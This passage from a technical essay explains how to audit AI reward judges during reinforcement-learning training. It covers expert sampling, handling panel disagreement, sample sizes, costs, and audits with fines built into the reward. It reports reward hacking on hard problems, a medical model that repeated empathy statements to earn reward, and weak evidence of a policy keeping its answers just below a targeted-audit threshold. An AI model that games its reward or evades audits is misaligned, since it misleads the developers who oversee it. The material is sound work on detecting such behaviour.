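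### Choosing what the experts read

The sample should come from the current policy, with extra weight on the answers that scored highest in their groups, because GRPO reinforces those most. Hard questions should also get extra weight, because Lyu and colleagues saw reward hacking only on hard problems. On those problems, a successful trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it receives a large advantage.

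In the closest documented practice, Lai and colleagues reviewed about 50 high-reward conversations by hand each day while training the consultation model Doctor-R1, and found that the model was repeating statements of empathy. They don't say that the reviewers were physicians. Anyone could notice that repetition, but it would take a specialist to catch a wrong drug dose.

Lai and colleagues also had two physicians score 40 cases to check the reward judge, Qwen3-8B. The judge's rankings correlated at about 0.24 with the physicians' and about 0.52 with GPT-4.1's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They describe the rankings of models as highly consistent, but the judge put GPT-5 first and the physicians put Baichuan-M2 first. A developer who had checked the judge only against GPT-4.1 would have been more confident in it than the physicians' scores justified.

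Oversampling high rewards makes the raw error rate misleading. Suppose experts read 150 outputs from the top tenth by reward and reject 24 (16%), then read 50 from the other nine tenths and reject 4 (8%). They have rejected 14% of the sample, but the estimate for all outputs is

$$0.1\times16\%+0.9\times8\%=8.8\%$$

Both figures are useful. The 16% describes what training is reinforcing most strongly, and the 8.8% describes what users would typically see.

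Software can also help choose which of the judge's verdicts people should check. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) does this for judges that pick the better of two answers. People first check a few verdicts. The software learns which kinds they tend to confirm and predicts whether they would confirm verdicts on similar comparisons. People then check the uncertain cases, and the process repeats. Finally, the software reverses the verdicts it predicts are wrong.

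On 2,949 comparisons of coding answers, AURA raised GPT-5.4's agreement with human preferences from 63.9% to 67.2%, using about 101 human checks. That is a net gain of about 97 correct verdicts. Checking 101 randomly chosen verdicts by hand would correct only about 36. Four standard methods that used 590 checks each lowered agreement.

Careful selection added little to this gain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA gained 3.3 points when it selected the verdicts for people to check and 2.8 when it picked them at random. Most of the benefit came from applying each human check to similar cases. That step could fail in a specialist field, where the software may treat a wrong blood test and the right one as almost the same. Zhang and colleagues used general questions and ordinary human preferences, with no specialists and no training rewards. An audit that checks only verdicts that look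 doubtful also can't measure how often the judge is wrong overall, so it still needs a random sample.

### Grading, and what to do when experts disagree

The graders should see outputs from the trained and untrained models in random order, without the judge's scores. They may still be able to tell which model wrote an answer if one model's answers are three times as long. The graders also need more time than the surgeons who chose between long answers in under 20 seconds.

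Each expert should say whether the whole output is acceptable before marking the rubric's criteria. Marking the criteria first could draw the expert's attention away from problems the rubric doesn't cover.

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well their verdicts can serve as a standard for the judge. The three ClinAlign physicians agreed unanimously on only 55.2% of answer pairs, so any two of them agreed on about 70% on average. Agreement between the ClinConsensus groups also depended on which model had written the answers, with a macro-F1 of 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 but 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. The difficult cases often involved plausible answers that omitted emergency thresholds, drug restrictions or follow-up plans. Policies trained on rubrics learn to write answers like these, so a panel may disagree more as training continues.

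But a panel can measure its disagreement. Suppose three experts grade each of 200 high-reward outputs.

| Experts who reject the output | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Three | 18 |
| Two | 12 |
| One | 24 |
| None | 146 |

By majority vote, the panel rejects 30 outputs, or 15%. The rate is 9% if only unanimous rejections count and 27% if one expert's rejection is enough. If each of these three rates is higher than the untrained model's corresponding rate, the conclusion doesn't depend on how the panel settles disagreements. Giving experts some outputs twice, without telling them, would show how consistent each expert is. The panel's general strictness or leniency matters less when the same experts grade both models, because much of it cancels out in the comparison.

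Majority voting reduces random errors. If each expert independently makes the wrong call 15% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong about 6% of the time. But majority voting works badly when only one expert notices a dangerous drug interaction, because the other two will outvote them. For safety, one specific objection should be enough for the panel to discuss an output, so that the other experts can check the objection.

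### What 200 outputs can show

If experts reject 30 of 200 high-reward outputs, the 95% interval for the true rejection rate is about 11% to 21%. Whether 15% is alarming depends on the untrained model's rate. Suppose the panel also reads 200 of the untrained model's high-reward outputs. If it rejects 10, the rate has risen by 10 points, with an interval of about 4 to 16, and training has very probably increased false credit. If it rejects 20, the rise is 5 points, with an interval of about −1.5 to 11.5, so the audit is inconclusive. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would require nearly 700 outputs from each model.

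The comparison should use the same reward cut-off for both models. If only 5% of the untrained model's outputs reach it, the AI judge must grade about 4,000 to find 200. That adds to the computing bill but takes no more of the experts' time.

Dangerous answers are harder to rule out. If the panel finds none in 200 outputs, the highest true rate $q$ that is still plausible satisfies

$$(1-q)^{200}=0.05,\qquad q\approx1.5\%$$

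At that rate, a model that answers 10,000 patients would give about 150 of them a dangerous answer. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 outputs with no dangerous answers. Developers could supplement the sample by planting dangerous errors in good answers, as Farrow and colleagues did, and counting how many the judge rewards. This tests the judge on rare errors without waiting for the policy to make them, but it doesn't measure how often the policy makes them.

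If three experts each graded 200 outputs from each of two models, at five minutes per output, the audit would take 100 hours of expert time. This would cost $2,400 at the ClinAlign physicians' rate of $24 an hour, or $18,700 at the $187 hourly rate of the lawyers who graded Korean legal answers. Either sum is small compared with the cost of having experts supply the rewards themselves, though repeating the audit at several points in training would multiply the cost.

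### From the result to a decision

The rejected outputs should show what needs fixing. If the judge gave credit for criteria that the experts say the outputs didn't meet, the judge is at fault, and developers can replace it or train it on the experts' verdicts, as Zheng and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. They should then test the new judge on outputs that the panel hasn't yet graded.

If experts reject an output that met the criteria the judge credited, the problem is in the rubric or in how the scores are added up. A panel that checked only individual criteria would miss this problem, as the coverage score did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Mahmoud and colleagues separated judge errors from rubric omissions in much the same way, but used AI reference judges instead of experts.

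If false credit is clearly higher than it was earlier in training, developers should stop and consider returning to the earlier version, which they can do only if they saved it. They also need to audit early, because much of the damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had appeared by step 50. A sensible schedule would audit the untrained model, the first saved version and several later ones, with the threshold for stopping set before anyone sees the results. No published experiment has tested such a schedule with experts.

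### Putting audits into the reward

The audits described so far measure the judge, but the rewards change only if developers act on the results. Wang and colleagues, who also showed that two equally accurate reward models can teach opposite faults, built audits into the reward. They audited with the gold reward from their other experiments, which also comes from reward models, and used no experts.

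During training, a policy based on Qwen normally received the score $z_p$ from a smaller reward model. With probability $p$, an audit replaced this with

$$R=z_g-F\max(0,\;z_p-z_g-\tau)$$

where $z_g$ is the gold score, $\tau$ is the amount of overrating that goes unpunished, and $F$ sets the size of the fine. Suppose the smaller model gives an answer 2.0, the gold score is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.5. The answer is overrated by 1.5, of which 1.0 is subject to the fine. With $F=5$ an audit changes the reward to −4.5, and with $F=50$ to −49.5.

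Wang and colleagues kept $p\times F$ equal to 1, so the expected fine for a given amount of overrating was the same whether audits were frequent with small fines or rare with large ones. Two Gemma models then compared the trained policy's answers with those of its starting model.

| Audits | Share of answers audited | $F$ | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0.666 |
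| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| Gold score without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | – | 0.757 |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the win rate by 3.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Most of the gain came from raising the share of answers audited from 2% to 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a point.

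Most of the improvement seems to come from the fine, rather than from the extra gold scores that more frequent audits give the policy to learn from. At a 5% audit rate, gold scores raised the win rate by 1.4 points without a fine and by 4.3 points with one.

Rare fines probably worked badly because they made training erratic. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt. With 2% of answers audited, only about 15% of these groups contained an audited answer, compared with 83% when 20% were audited. The rare fines were so large that a few answers dominated the updates. The experiment didn't use GRPO, which would limit this effect because dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of eight below about 2.65 in size. But this would also make a fine of 50 little more effective than a fine of 5, so rare severe audits seem unlikely to do better under GRPO.

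Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the training reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from another family did. They produced the best win rate of any partial audit, but they covered 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5% because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. Targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, about the same as the 0.28 points for random audits at 5%.

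A policy might also learn to avoid a targeted audit by keeping its answers just below the threshold. Wang and colleagues looked for this with a method economists use to detect taxpayers who report incomes just under a tax threshold. Under targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference includes zero (−0.2% to 7.6%), so the evidence of avoidance is weak. The policy didn't avoid audits on a large scale, because the share of audited answers went up.

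Experts couldn't replace the gold reward in this design. Auditing 5% of the answers meant scoring about 15,000 of them in a run that took seven to nine hours. At five minutes per answer, that would take about 160 experts eight hours. Developers could more realistically use a panel's verdicts to train a better auditing model, then use that model to check randomly chosen answers during training while the panel keeps checking the model's verdicts.
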